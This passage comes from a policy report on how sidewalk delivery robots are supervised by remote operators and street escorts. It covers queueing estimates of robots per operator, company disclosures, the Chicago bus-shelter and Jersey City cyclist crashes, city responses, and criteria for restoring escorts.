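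The two accounts are consistent if "fully autonomous" means that the software drives and a person helps when it fails. In this report's terms, Coco has moved from remote driving toward remote monitoring with occasional assistance or driving. The change is gradual, because Coco planned to run the new robots alongside the roughly 300 older ones already in Los Angeles. HuffPost's Greek edition still mentioned remote human intervention in an article from August 2026 or later.

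The same article reported about 1,000 deliveries a day in Los Angeles, which shows why the company wanted the change. A robot that travels a mile to the customer and a mile back at 5 mph, with a few minutes' wait at the door, is out for about half an hour. If 1,000 such trips were spread evenly over a 12-hour day, about 42 robots would be out at any moment. With one remote driver per robot, Coco would need about 42 drivers working at once, and more at dinner time.

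#### Who goes to a stuck Coco

When Coco Robotics (2026) announced its Washington service in July, it claimed that every ten robots create about one full-time local job in work such as maintenance, charging, monitoring and field support. At that rate, 300 robots would create 30 jobs. If the robots run 12 hours every day, about 14 of those workers are on duty at once. They must cover an area from the beaches at Santa Monica and Venice to downtown, and they spend part of their time on charging and repairs.

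Coco arrived in Britain in the autumn of 2026. *Coco appoints Tyred as UK partner for delivery robot fleet operations* (Musa, 2026) reports that it hired the London firm Tyred to handle emergency call-outs, along with battery swaps, cleaning and overnight storage. The article is sponsored content and gives no response time for call-outs.

Coco has published large totals but few rates. The Los Angeles Times reported about 1 million miles and more than 500,000 deliveries, or about two miles per delivery, which fits a one-mile trip each way. Coco hasn't separated the miles people drove from those software drove, a breakdown NHTSA required from Nuro. A large share must date from the years of remote driving, so the total is better evidence about Coco's drivers, network and hardware than about how safely its new software crosses a road.

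### Starting with escorts or with remote drivers

Panasonic's approach was expensive, probably using five people to run four slow robots at the peak of the escorted stage. But it let the software drive from early on, with someone close by to catch its mistakes, while the remote operator practised. Because the operator was connected from the first day, Panasonic could also find dead spots in the phone network while an escort was still there.

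Coco's robots could not move without a connection, so Coco would have noticed any dead spot they reached. Its operators also learned the work on real orders, so customers paid for part of the training. But nobody was nearby when a motor failed. Remote driving also makes it hard to judge the software, because a person does the difficult parts. Each time Coco hands a task to the software, it has to gather new evidence that the software can do that task, with a remote operator supervising in place of an on-site escort.

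The operator's delay matters more at higher speeds. Coco 2 can travel at up to 13 mph (21 km/h) on roads and in bike lanes, where the law allows. With the reaction time, half-second delay and braking assumed earlier, a remote operator needs about 5 metres to stop a robot at 5 mph and about 16 metres at 13 mph. Panasonic posted four people along its route when it tested 9 km/h. Jones reported that Coco's robots spend about a week mapping a new city before launching there, and did not mention escorts. A week may be enough to find the curb ramps and narrow paths, but it is very little time to learn how drivers react to a knee-high robot in their lane.

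Starship's approach works only for a company with a long operating record, and only to the extent that the new streets resemble the old ones. Starship's work in Finland and Tallinn had already given it most of the evidence it needed for winter operation. A company without such a record could reasonably combine the other two methods, using remote operators from the first trip and escorts at crossings until its software has a record there.

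Much of the history above depends on what the companies chose to announce:

| Claim | Who made it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One operator ran four robots in Fujisawa without escorts | Panasonic | NEDO gives the same account, but it funded the project |
| AI software lets one operator handle ten robots | Panasonic | The police approved the trial; no published workload figures |
| People monitor the Stockholm robots and can help at any time | Starship | Researchers confirm that the robots run unaccompanied, but haven't described the control room |
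| Coco's robots suffer almost no vandalism | Coco | The Los Angeles Times mentions reports of people knocking them over and blocking them |
| Coco 2 is fully autonomous | Coco | No published intervention rate |
| Ten robots create about one local job | Coco | None |

Cities are well placed to fill these gaps because all three companies need their goodwill to expand. A city could make the next permit conditional on reporting the number of remote interventions per 1,000 crossings and the time staff took to reach each stuck robot.

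## How many robots one remote operator can supervise

A remote operator who watches a single robot costs about as much per hour as an escort, so the savings come from having each operator supervise more robots. Most of the savings come from the first few extra robots. In their cost model, Kim and colleagues use an operator's wage of $24 an hour and 25 deliveries per robot per day. Over a 12-hour day, one operator per robot would cost $11.52 a delivery, more than three times the $3.49 delivery fee in the same model. With four robots per operator the cost falls to $2.88, and with ten to $1.15.

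Each extra robot adds to the risk because the operator has to step in more often, and while they steer one robot round a scooter, nobody watches the others. A company that sets how many robots each operator supervises to cut its wage bill is also deciding how long its robots may drive unwatched and how long a stuck one may block somebody's way.

### One more robot at a time

Japan's criteria for trial permits, as the Kagoshima police apply them, make companies raise the number of robots per operator slowly. Before one operator may run several robots, the company must have tried each robot at the same site with one operator per robot and confirmed that it runs safely there. The company then normally adds robots one at a time, and each addition is a new trial that needs its own permit application. Going from one robot to ten takes nine more applications, which means nine weeks of waiting at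 the usual week of police review, plus the time spent on the street.

The operator must also be able to follow the surroundings of all the robots at once, by video and sound. Sound is harder to follow, because ten street microphones played together are just noise. A control room could play audio only from robots near a crossing and use software to flag sirens and shouting from the rest. The permit conditions also forbid robots from travelling side by side.

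When the operator takes manual control of one robot, the company needs a plan for the others. In the two examples the police give, the other robots stop safely by themselves or a second operator quickly takes them over.

The automatic stop is cheap to build, but it can keep robots idle for much of the time. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of manual help three times per hour of driving. Ten robots then need help after every two minutes of driving, on average, and all ten stand still for the two minutes it takes, so they are idle half the time. Five robots would be idle a third of the time.

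### Why ten robots are too many

Dividing an operator's hour by the time each robot needs gives a misleading estimate of how many robots the operator can supervise. The same robots each need six minutes of help an hour, so one operator seems able to serve ten.

That would work only if each request arrived just as the last one ended. In practice requests overlap, so some have to wait. The simplest model for this is a *single-server queue*, in which one operator handles requests in turn, and both the gaps between requests and the time each one takes are random. If λ is the number of requests per hour from all the robots, and μ is the number the operator could handle per hour, the average wait is (λ/μ) / (μ − λ) hours. Here μ is 30. Five robots send 15 requests an hour, so the average wait is 0.5/15 of an hour, or 2 minutes. Nine robots send 27, so the average wait is 0.9/3 of an hour, or 18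 minutes. With ten robots, the line grows without limit.

Those figures are too pessimistic, because the formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however long the line is, while a waiting robot makes no new requests. The calculation for one factory mechanic who looks after several machines fits the robots better. It uses r, the help time divided by the driving time between requests, which here is 2/20 = 0.1. For n robots, S(n) = 1 + n × r × S(n − 1), with S(0) = 1. The operator is free for a share 1/S(n) of the time, and the average wait in minutes is 2n / (1 − 1/S(n)) − 22. For five robots S is 1.77, so the operator is free 56 percent of the time and a robot waits 0.9 minutes on average.

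| Robots | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, corrected | Requests that wait over 2 minutes (corrected) | Operator busy (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 min | 0.4 min | 7% | 27% |
| 5 | 2.0 min | 0.9 min | 17% | 44% |
| 7 | 4.7 min | 1.7 min | 29% | 59% |
| 9 | 18 min | 2.8 min | 43% | 73% |
| 10 | No limit | 3.5 min | 51% | 79% |

The correction makes nine robots look much better, but partly because stuck robots send no new requests. With nine, an average of 1.7 are standing still, either waiting or getting help. The last column also matters for hazards that never produce a request, such as a robot drifting toward a curb it hasn't detected. The operator is busy with one robot for 26 minutes of every hour when supervising five, and for 44 minutes when supervising nine.

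If the operator needs an extra half minute to understand each scene, the corrected wait for nine robots rises from 2.8 to 4.7 minutes. A company should therefore time the whole session, from when the operator opens the video to when they stop watching that robot, not just the steering.

Robots wait less when operators share them. If two operators each look after their own five robots, a robot waits 56 seconds on average. If they share all ten, the ratio is still one to five, but the average wait falls to 19 seconds because one operator can answer while the other is busy. However, an operator may then be called to a street they haven't looked at all day. In Japan, the two would also have to hand over legal responsibility each time a robot passed from one to the other.

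### Requests that arrive together

All these figures are based on the assumption that robots run into trouble independently, but some problems affect many robots at once. Rain can blur the cameras of every robot in the district within a few minutes. A network fault can cut off the whole fleet, and when the connection returns, every robot that stopped may need help at the same time. A street closed for a parade stops each robot that tries to use it.

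If nine robots call at the same time and each needs two minutes, the last waits 16 minutes and the average wait is 8 minutes. A second operator cuts these to 8 and 3.6 minutes. Nine robots driving ten hours a day for 30 days make about 8,100 requests, so one shower a month that makes them all call at once adds only half a second to the monthly average. The company should therefore look at the worst quarter of an hour in the month as well as the average.

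Planners can size a remote support centre with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use and which extends the single queue above to several clerks. The formula assumes that calls are independent, so it doesn't fit an emergency that makes many vehicles call at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers an emergency in which vehicles would send 147,000 requests at once to 19,072 remote drivers in the United States, or nearly eight requests per driver. If each request took two minutes, the last vehicles would wait 14 minutes.

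A company can prepare for this more cheaply than by keeping many spare operators. It can recall the robots when bad weather is forecast, route some of them along different streets, and give the operator one command that parks every robot in a safe place. It can also rehearse while escorts are still on the street, by having all the robots send help requests in the same minute.

### Where the robot waits

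If a robot waits three minutes for a remote operator on a wide sidewalk, the customer's food gets a little colder. The same wait on a narrow sidewalk can trap a wheelchair user behind the robot, and in a crossing it lasts many times longer than the green light. An average over all three obscures the waits in crossings, which are the only ones likely to kill someone.

Putting crossing calls at the front of the line has limited benefit because the operator may already be helping another robot. In the five-robot example, the operator is already busy when 35 percent of requests arrive, and in this model the current job still has two minutes to run on average. To answer a crossing call sooner, the operator has to be able to leave the current robot, which is acceptable only if it is standing somewhere harmless. One workable rule is that an operator never leaves a robot in a crossing, and that no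 other robot may start a crossing it might need help with until the operator is free.

This makes crossings a regular part of the workload. If a robot reaches four crossings an hour and the operator spends a minute on each, that adds four minutes to the original six. Dividing the hour by ten minutes gives six robots per operator instead of ten, before allowing for any waiting. The load is predictable, though, because each robot's distance from the next curb is known. Software can book the operator in advance and slow one robot slightly so that two don't arrive together.

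A route with few crossings can support a higher ratio of robots to operators than a downtown route with the same robots and staff. A company should set a ratio for each operating domain and lower it during hours when crossings are busy.

### What studies of one operator and several vehicles show

Wolf and colleagues cite an argument by Dix and others that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because of the mental effort of understanding each situation. In their own control centre, a *remote operator* works with one vehicle at a time, while a *fleet manager* watches the rest, sorts the requests and passes on those that involve driving. They accept that one person might do both jobs in a small fleet. They also consider letting the fleet manager stop a vehicle, but doubt that an overview of the fleet gives enough awareness to do it well.

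The framework is based on the literature and expert discussions, so it doesn't give a number of robots per operator. It does give a reason to count both fleet managers and remote operators. A company with one of each for ten robots has one person for every five robots, even if it advertises a ratio of one to ten.

The roadworks simulation by Colley and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest to a direct test. Up to four cars needed help at once, so it tested the bunched requests that the queue formula leaves out. Four cars already strained participants who drew paths by hand, but participants coped better when choosing an offered path. A company that switches its operators from drawing paths to approving them may be able to have each one supervise more robots. The cars avoided collisions by themselves, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about unwatched robots.

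Researchers have used mathematical models to study larger fleets. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) models a support centre in which a car that predicts trouble sends many simulations of the next few moments to remote staff, who respond before the car arrives. Each call for help therefore creates a batch of tasks. The paper bases staffing on the probability that tasks exceed the centre's capacity, which is a better safety criterion than the average wait. In the model, staffing must grow roughly in proportion to batch size to keep the same risk of overload.

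One analysis concludes that remote centres are already substantially more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. That seems plausible even with many staff per request, because a safety driver is paid even when nothing goes wrong. The result depends on the assumed rate and length of requests, and it does not show how well a tired person handles the tenth task in a batch.

Remote driving can also save labour without anyone supervising two vehicles at once. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated replacing 250 truck drivers with 125 remote ones. Half as many drivers were enough because a remote driver can switch to another truck between trips. The longer the remote centre's opening hours, the fewer remote drivers it needed.

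A sidewalk robot stands still while a restaurant packs the food or a customer comes downstairs. If a robot moves for 60 percent of its shift, one remote driver could in principle handle 1.7 robots and still give each moving one full attention. In practice the number would be lower because lunch orders arrive together. Supervising two robots that move at the same time is a different job, even if companies report both arrangements as "two robots per operator".

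### What companies state, and what they count

Serve Robotics has published one of the clearest figures. In a filing for 2023, reproduced by Kim and colleagues, the company reported that one remote supervisor could monitor up to four moving robots at once. It also estimated that its robots could navigate over 80 percent of their environment autonomously. If the rest took a fifth of the driving time and the operator's full attention, four robots would keep one operator busy 80 percent of the time, so four looks close to the limit for that software.

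Kim and colleagues' cost table lists the 80 percent as the share of deliveries that need remote help, but the filing does not say that. A robot could drive most of every route by itself and still need remote help on each delivery. Serve's other figure is that fewer than one delivery in 500 needed physical assistance as of January 2024. It counts trips by field staff and excludes problems that operators solved remotely.

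The four-robot figure is also old. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K* for 2025 reports a fleet of over 2,000 robots and still describes remote supervisors who watch by video and help at crossings, but its account of daily operations gives no ratio of robots to supervisors. The new robots reach 11 mph, up from 7 mph for the earlier model. While a supervisor spends two minutes helping one robot, another can travel 590 metres unwatched at the new top speed, compared with 375 metres at the old one. Evidence that one person can supervise four robots at the lower speed therefore doesn't carry over to the higher speed. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* notes that the public record includes neither the current ratio nor how often production deliveries need remote help.

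Robotaxi companies quote much higher numbers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey rejects the description of these agents as "overseeing" the fleet, which Axios used in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), because they don't monitor any car continuously. They answer questions from the cars' software, usually within seconds, and then return to a pool for the next one, while the car keeps driving itself.

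The ratio of 43 cars per agent also includes parked cars. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If they average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. The agents include a specialist team for crashes, police and towing, and the software sends each request only to someone certified for it, so only some of the agents can answer any given request.

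Waymo doesn't say how often its cars send requests for help, but its staffing limits how much time agents can spend on each trip. Seventy agents have 4,200 minutes of working time per hour, and 400,000 trips a week is about 2,400 an hour, so agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average trip even if they never paused. The true figure must be lower, because queues would keep growing if agents had no idle time.

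The other companies disclosed less. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the office asked refused to say how often remote staff step in. Motional came closest, writing that unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6 percent. Both are shares of an unknown total, so they show that the software got better at one problem but not how much work remains. Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and connect only when software assigns them a car, and the company gave no ratio of staff to cars either.

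The companies have reasonable arguments for not publishing their rates. May Mobility said that its rates change quickly and that companies measure them differently, so a comparison could mislead. Waymo added that its software settles the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so a count of requests would overstate how much people are involved. Both points support publishing a definition with the number, but they are weaker reasons to publish nothing, since a company needs this count to staff its own control room.

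Whether one operator can supervise many robots depends on what happens when a robot's request for help goes unanswered. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if its request gets no reply, for example by pulling off the freeway. Similarly, one operator could supervise more sidewalk robots if each robot can always reach a safe place to wait. A robot that can't finish crossing a street without help needs an operator free each time it crosses.

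Working hours open another gap between the figures. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, averaging three and a half days a week, or 42 hours. A desk that is open all 168 hours of the week therefore needs four employees. At May Mobility, someone whose day runs from 9:45 to 18:00 has 80 minutes of breaks and works for 84 percent of it. An invented company with 200 robots shows how far apart honest ratios can be:

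| What the company counts | Robots | Staff | Robots per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots owned, operators on shift | 200 | 25 | 8 |
| Robots out on the street, operators on shift | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| Robots moving, operators at their desks | 60 | 20 | 3 |

Only the last row resembles the ratio in the queue examples or in Serve's older filing. Even that row is an average. When lunch orders peak while two operators are on a break, the same company might have 80 moving robots and 18 people at their desks, or 4.4 robots each. A permit application should state this worst planned case, because the operators on duty then will have to manage it.

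## Failures after the escort has left, and when to bring escorts back

In March 2026, two sidewalk robots, one from Serve and one from Coco, smashed through glass bus shelters in Chicago within about two days of each other. Only remote operators were supervising them. The companies said nobody was hurt. The crashes are unusually well documented because each company later gave a cause.

### Two bus shelters

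On Sunday 22 March a Serve robot crashed into a bus shelter on North Racine Avenue in the West Town neighbourhood. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* describes a video in which it passes almost half the shelter and then veers into the glass. The robot stood still for a few moments and then backed up several feet. Other videos show it driving away with glass falling off its lid.

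Even the time of the crash is uncertain. A businessman whose cameras filmed it said it happened in the morning, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of GRASP Lab, a University of Pennsylvania robotics laboratory, gives the time as about 4 p.m.

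Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors failed at once and that the glass was hard to see in the robot's video. He probably meant that none of the three detected the glass, not that they broke. Serve counts on each sensor to catch what the others miss. If each sensor independently missed a pane once in 100 approaches, all three would miss it once in a million. But if clean, wet glass in dull light makes each sensor miss half the time, all three would miss it once in eight approaches in those conditions.

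Nobody has said publicly whether a remote operator was watching or who ordered the robot to reverse and drive off. Serve said its local team cleaned up "as soon as we learned about the incident", according to CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, but gave no response time. The person who posted one of the videos said a worker collected the robot and left the glass behind, according to the Greek site Newsbeast.

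Noticing danger is one of a supervisor's four jobs. Here nobody noticed it, so nobody stopped the robot. An escort would probably not have prevented the crash, because an escort needs about 1.5 seconds to react. If the robot turned when it was a metre from the glass at 6 km/h, it hit the pane 0.6 seconds later. But an escort could have kept people away from the glass and kept a possibly damaged robot from driving on.

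The Coco crash happened on Tuesday 24 March at North Avenue and Larrabee Street. Carl Hansen, the company's head of government relations, said that dull light made the glass hard for the sensors to detect. A remote operator then chose to go round one of the shelter's posts by driving through the shelter. The operator didn't notice the danger because the camera didn't show it. An escort would very likely have prevented the crash, since someone standing there could have seen the shelter's walls and had time to press a button during the detour. Coco said its team retrieved the robot and cleared the area.

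The crash came less than two weeks after Coco announced it would start using a new positioning system from the mapping company Niantic Spatial. Coco didn't mention the system in its explanation, and nobody has shown a link, but it is reasonable to ask whether the robot was already using it.

Serve responded by making its robots slow down near bus shelters. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter, but the robot still can't detect the glass, and it slows down only where its map shows a shelter. Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter and gave them more training. This rule is clearer, but it doesn't cover glass doors or shop windows.

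The crashes also weaken the argument that a robot with no more energy than a brisk walker can do little harm. Both robots hit hard enough to shatter a glass panel, and Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident who campaigns against the robots, pointed out that a child could have been on the other side.

### The cyclist in Jersey City

Conor Shannon was cycling home on Varick Street in Jersey City, New Jersey, at about 5 p.m. on 22 October 2025 when an Avride robot entered the bike lane. He went over the handlebars and suffered a concussion and a broken clavicle, according to the Miami Herald's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). Avride had been delivering there for Uber Eats since February 2025.

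A witness, Sarah Ahern, told News 12 that the robot pulled into the street directly in Shannon's path, then tried to turn and finish its delivery. She blocked it with her leg and photographed it before it left. The accounts come from the injured man, who plans to sue, and one bystander, and they don't establish whether a remote operator saw the crash or whether Avride sent anybody.

If Ahern's account is right, neither the software nor an operator noticed the cyclist in time, nobody kept the robot at the scene afterwards, and nobody from the company helped the unconscious man. An escort at the robot's side would probably have prevented the collision. A cyclist at 20 km/h is 28 metres away five seconds before he arrives, so an escort who looks along the lane before the robot enters it has time to hold the robot back. An escort ten metres behind might have been too late to stop the robot, but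 could still have called an ambulance.

That part of the failure is easy to fix. A robot can stop and call an operator whenever its motion sensors register a hard knock, and stay stopped until a person has looked through every camera.

### Smaller failures

Shorter reports cover other kinds of failure. Newsbeast mentions the Miami and Los Angeles cases, and Briefly's *Residents Rage Against Fleet of Delivery Robots Taking Over Chicago* quotes the person hurt by the flag. 404 Media's *Delivery Robots* summarises the police report on the Starship collision. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes the pile-up of Coco robots.

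| What happened | Job that failed | Would an escort have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Coco robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami and a train destroyed it | Moving the robot | Probably, if one person could push it clear |
| A Serve robot entered an active police scene in Los Angeles | Noticing; dealing with police | Almost certainly |
| A Chicago resident stumbled over a robot, hit an eyelid on its visibility flag and needed stitches | Unclear, since nobody has said whether the robot was moving | Perhaps, because an adult is easier to see than the robot |
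| A Starship robot knocked over a pedestrian; an employee later wanted to offer insurance details and "promo codes" | Noticing or stopping; dealing with people | Unclear without the robot's speed and distance |
| Several Coco robots rerouted at once as they left their Chicago station on 31 August 2026 and blocked a sidewalk | Noticing; moving the robots | One person at the station door could have held them back |

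### Wheelchairs and ambulances

Disability advocates worry most about blocked sidewalks, which are also the problem escorts solve most reliably, because an escort can usually push a stalled robot aside within a minute. But there is little public evidence about these blockages. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports critics' complaint that robots block wheelchair users but doesn't describe a particular case. In Glendale, California, Ardy Kassakhian, now the mayor, told a reporter that he had seen broken-down robots obstructing the sidewalk and a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person. He didn't say how long either lasted. Without that and the sidewalk's width, nobody can tell whether an operator should have cleared the robot in seconds or a colleague needed twenty minutes to arrive.

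David Rodriguez of the robot company Robot.com, formerly Kiwibot, said that robots don't belong on sidewalks too narrow for them to pass a wheelchair. He declined to name a minimum width, which makes the principle hard to enforce.

There is even less evidence that robots have obstructed emergency vehicles. The organiser of the Chicago petition said he had received reports of robots behaving erratically at crosswalks and blocking emergency vehicles, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. The article includes no street, date or fire crew. An escort would normally keep a robot at the curb when a siren approaches, so a confirmed case would be a strong reason to bring escorts back at crossings. The fire department's records and the robots' recordings could confirm or refute the claim.

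### Counts without hours

The incident form on Robertson's petition had about 350 entries in December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025), and more than 1,000 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The increase could reflect more robots, more signatures or the publicity after the shelter crashes.

A rough calculation shows how little the count establishes. About 650 entries in 147 days works out to about 4.4 a day. GRASP Lab's article puts the two companies' Chicago fleet at about 100 robots. If each ran eight hours a day, people filed one report for every 180 robot-hours. But if only one affected person in ten knew about the form, there was one event every 18 robot-hours. If instead half the entries were general objections, there was one every 360. All three figures would change if the fleet numbered in the hundreds,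 as Briefly reports.

The companies have the opposite problem, because they publish large totals and few events. Coco said that in more than one million miles of deliveries no robot had hit "a structure like this" before. One event in a million miles is compatible with a true rate of one in about 210,000 miles. The company also chose the category after the crash, and almost any accident is the first of its kind if the category is narrow enough. The million miles also include other cities and years of remote driving.

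In its statement about the shelter crash, Serve said its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident", so it apparently didn't count that crash as serious. The company's 99.8 percent completion rate, relayed by TechDefused (2025), measures whether the food arrived, so a delivery would count as a success even if the robot knocked somebody over on the way.

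The data needed to settle the question probably exist. Chicago's transportation and consumer protection departments review monthly reports from both companies, according to the public radio station WBEZ (2026). After the crashes, however, IBTimes Singapore wrote that the city had published no totals for complaints, near misses or collisions. Santa Monica's programme manager told Next City that complaints are infrequent with 50 to 100 Coco robots on the street, but he gave no number of complaints or hours.

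No single body collects these reports across American cities. A lawyer quoted by the Inquirer suggested the federal government could take a larger role, since the same companies run robots in several states. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists the Serve crash as *Incident 1567*. The database helps people learn what can go wrong, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody reports uneventful trips.

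Residents could judge most of this for themselves if Chicago published each company's monthly hours and crossings alongside its remote interventions and rescue times.

### Petitions, bans and replies

Robertson's petition asks Chicago to pause the robots until the city publishes its findings on safety and disability access, holds a public hearing and sets clear rules. It had about 2,350 signatures in December 2025 and more than 4,600 by October 2026, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*. The pilot that allows the robots ends in May 2027 unless the city council extends it or stops it sooner.

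The widely reported bans in Chicago covered only two small areas by June 2026, according to MyJoyOnline. In the 1st Ward, more than 80 percent of residents who answered a survey opposed the robots. Alderman Daniel La Spata refused any further expansion there but did not ask Coco to leave the small area where it already ran. Alderman Walter Burnett, whose ward includes the site of the Serve crash, said he would judge the companies on their safety record at the end of the pilot.

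Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was meant to show how the robots perform and what needs improvement, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. In early December 2026, Serve moved into three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026).

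Glendale went from a possible moratorium to a permit system within a few months. The robots had appeared without warning, and at first councillors didn't know whose they were. In September 2026 the council approved a one-year pilot in which two companies can each run up to 30 robots, once they sign agreements that the city can cancel with 30 days' notice. Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* reports that Councilmember Elen Asatryan pressed for shorter deadlines for dealing with broken-down robots. Shorter deadlines would matter more to a wheelchair user blocked by a robot than the 30-robot limit does.

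Toronto has banned robots from its sidewalks since 2021. The ban removes the risk but also prevents the city from learning how well a supervised service would work there. West Hollywood instead fines companies when their robots break disability-access rules or leave their permitted area, and spends the money on accessible sidewalks.

Serve and Coco offered to pay for the shelters, and Serve put a joking apology on the repaired one. Kashani argued that every robot trip replaces a car trip, which would make streets safer overall. That is true only of deliveries that would otherwise go by car, so it doesn't help a pedestrian on a block where couriers used to arrive by bicycle. In Britain, Starship's Danny Pass said that the robots are polite and have fitted into many communities since 2018.

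Two class actions in Chicago accuse Coco and Serve of collecting facial and hand data through their robots' cameras. Both companies deny it. The suits also affect supervision, because a remote operator who can't see or record the street can't replace an escort.

### Triggers for going back a stage

Before a company withdraws an escort, it should write down what would bring the escort back. After a crash, managers with orders to fill will be strongly tempted to call it a rare event. The thresholds below are examples, not a published standard.

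| Trigger | What stops | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| A robot injures someone, or hits a person, vehicle or building | That robot and every robot that could share the fault | Escorts wherever the same hazard exists |
| A robot is still in a crossing when the lights change | All trips over that crossing | A person at that crossing |
| Ten or more lost signals in a week of 200 crossings | Crossings in the area with the weak signal | People at those crossings, or a different route |
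| New navigation or perception software | Nothing, if only a few robots get it first | Escorts for those few robots |
| A new district, or the first snow | Unescorted trips on the affected streets | Escorts there |
| The field team misses its deadline twice in a month | Trips in the outer part of the area | A standby worker closer to the robots |

Triggers should be sensitive enough to catch a problem, but not so sensitive that the company starts ignoring them. At the stall rates assumed earlier and 100 crossings a day, a trigger on every stall would fire every five days, and one on stalls the operator fails to clear before the lights change would fire about every 25 days. Even the second rate is high enough to justify posting a person at the worst crossing.

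The signal threshold works the same way. Suppose the company normally loses the signal four times a week in 200 crossings. If the losses are independent, ten or more will occur by chance in only about one week in 120. If the true rate triples, losses will reach ten in three weeks out of four. A company that expects two losses a week should set a lower threshold. Korosec's *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots* quotes Kashani as saying that a company needs to be able "to manage really unreliable networks", so this threshold is likely to matter even to a company with good software.

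Anybody on duty, including an operator in their first week, should be able to stop a robot or the whole fleet. The person who signed the decision to withdraw the escorts should decide how fully to bring them back. That person may add escorts beyond what the table requires but may not waive a trigger. To lift the restriction, the company should need a second signature from somebody outside the delivery business, such as the city, the police or an insurer.

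### Which robots stop, and how they start again

Japan's trial permits already contain most of a procedure for restarting trials. After an accident, the Kagoshima police require a company to halt trials of the robot involved and of any others that could have the same fault. If a system fault caused the accident, the company must find the cause and agree with the police on how to prevent a repeat. If the robot drives itself or runs out of its operator's sight, it must also pass the road check again. The police also advise companies to report safety faults and cases where a robot inconvenienced people, even if there was no accident.

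In Chicago, this rule would have affected the two companies quite differently. Serve's fault lay in how its sensors detect glass, so every robot with the same sensors could have the same fault, in Chicago and elsewhere. Halting a fleet of some 2,000 robots over one broken pane seems excessive. A sensible version of the rule would keep them away from glass shelters until the company had tested a fix.

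The fault in Coco's case was an operator's decision, so any robot the same operators could steer was exposed to it, whatever its hardware. The Japanese text uses the phrase "system faults or the like", and it isn't clear whether that covers a bad decision by a person. Companies should assume it does. Neither company has mentioned pausing other robots in its published statements.

A company could adapt the Japanese steps like this:

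1. Stop the robot and keep it there, unless it endangers someone by staying. Help anyone who is hurt, warn traffic and call the police.
2. Save the recordings from the robot and the control room, including what the operator could see on the screen.
3. Stop every robot that could share the fault. If nobody knows the cause yet, stop all robots in the same operating domain.
4. Find the cause and restage the event on a closed site.
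5. Agree the remedy with the police or the city.
6. Repeat the road check in the same light and weather as the accident.
7. Return to the street with escorts where the hazard exists, and withdraw them only when the robot meets its original criteria again.

The closed-site test for a shelter crash could use a real glass panel and 300 approaches from different angles. If the robot never touches the glass, it probably fails less than once in 100 approaches. The company also has to vary how clean the glass is, because a robot that passes every test on a dirty panel could still drive into a clean one. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's engineering dean, said that dirt and snow make a shelter easier to detect, while rain can wash it clear.

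Sometimes the company won't find the cause. The Japanese rule then keeps a trial halted if a system fault caused the accident, which is safe but could end a service over an event nobody can reproduce. If nobody was hurt, a reasonable compromise is to restart in a smaller domain and require more escorted hours than the first time. After an injury, the company should stay off that kind of street until it can explain what happened.

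### Whether escorts are worth the money

The strongest objection is cost. At the $24 hourly wage and 25 deliveries a day used earlier, an escort for every robot adds $11.52 to the cost of each delivery, while the delivery fee is $3.49. A million miles at 5 mph takes 200,000 hours, so escorting every mile would cost $4.8 million to prevent perhaps one crash like Coco's. The escort might also fail to prevent the crash, as in the Serve case.

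This is a good argument against bringing escorts back everywhere and permanently. It is weaker against bringing them back to a few places for a few weeks, because serious risks are concentrated at crossings and on unfamiliar streets.

Posting one person at a crossing for the five busiest hours of the day costs $120, or $1.20 per delivery if 100 deliveries pass in that time. Three such crossings on one route would cost $3.60 per delivery, more than the whole fee, so the company can't staff every difficult crossing. It can staff the worst one and either route the robots around the others or close those to robots at dinner time.

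Expanding into a new district costs less because only some of the robots need an escort. Escorting two robots for 12 hours a day over two weeks takes 336 hours and costs about $8,100, which is what ten robots would earn in delivery fees in nine days. On the South Side, that would let Serve see how its robots handle the local bus shelters, broken paving and drivers before they all operate there without escorts.

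Adding remote operators is often a weaker substitute for bringing back escorts. It shortens the wait when several robots need help, but a robot that can't detect glass may not request help. In the Coco crash, an operator was already steering. If the camera doesn't show the hazard, a second person watching the same picture will probably miss it too, so the company should send someone to the street or keep the robot away from it.
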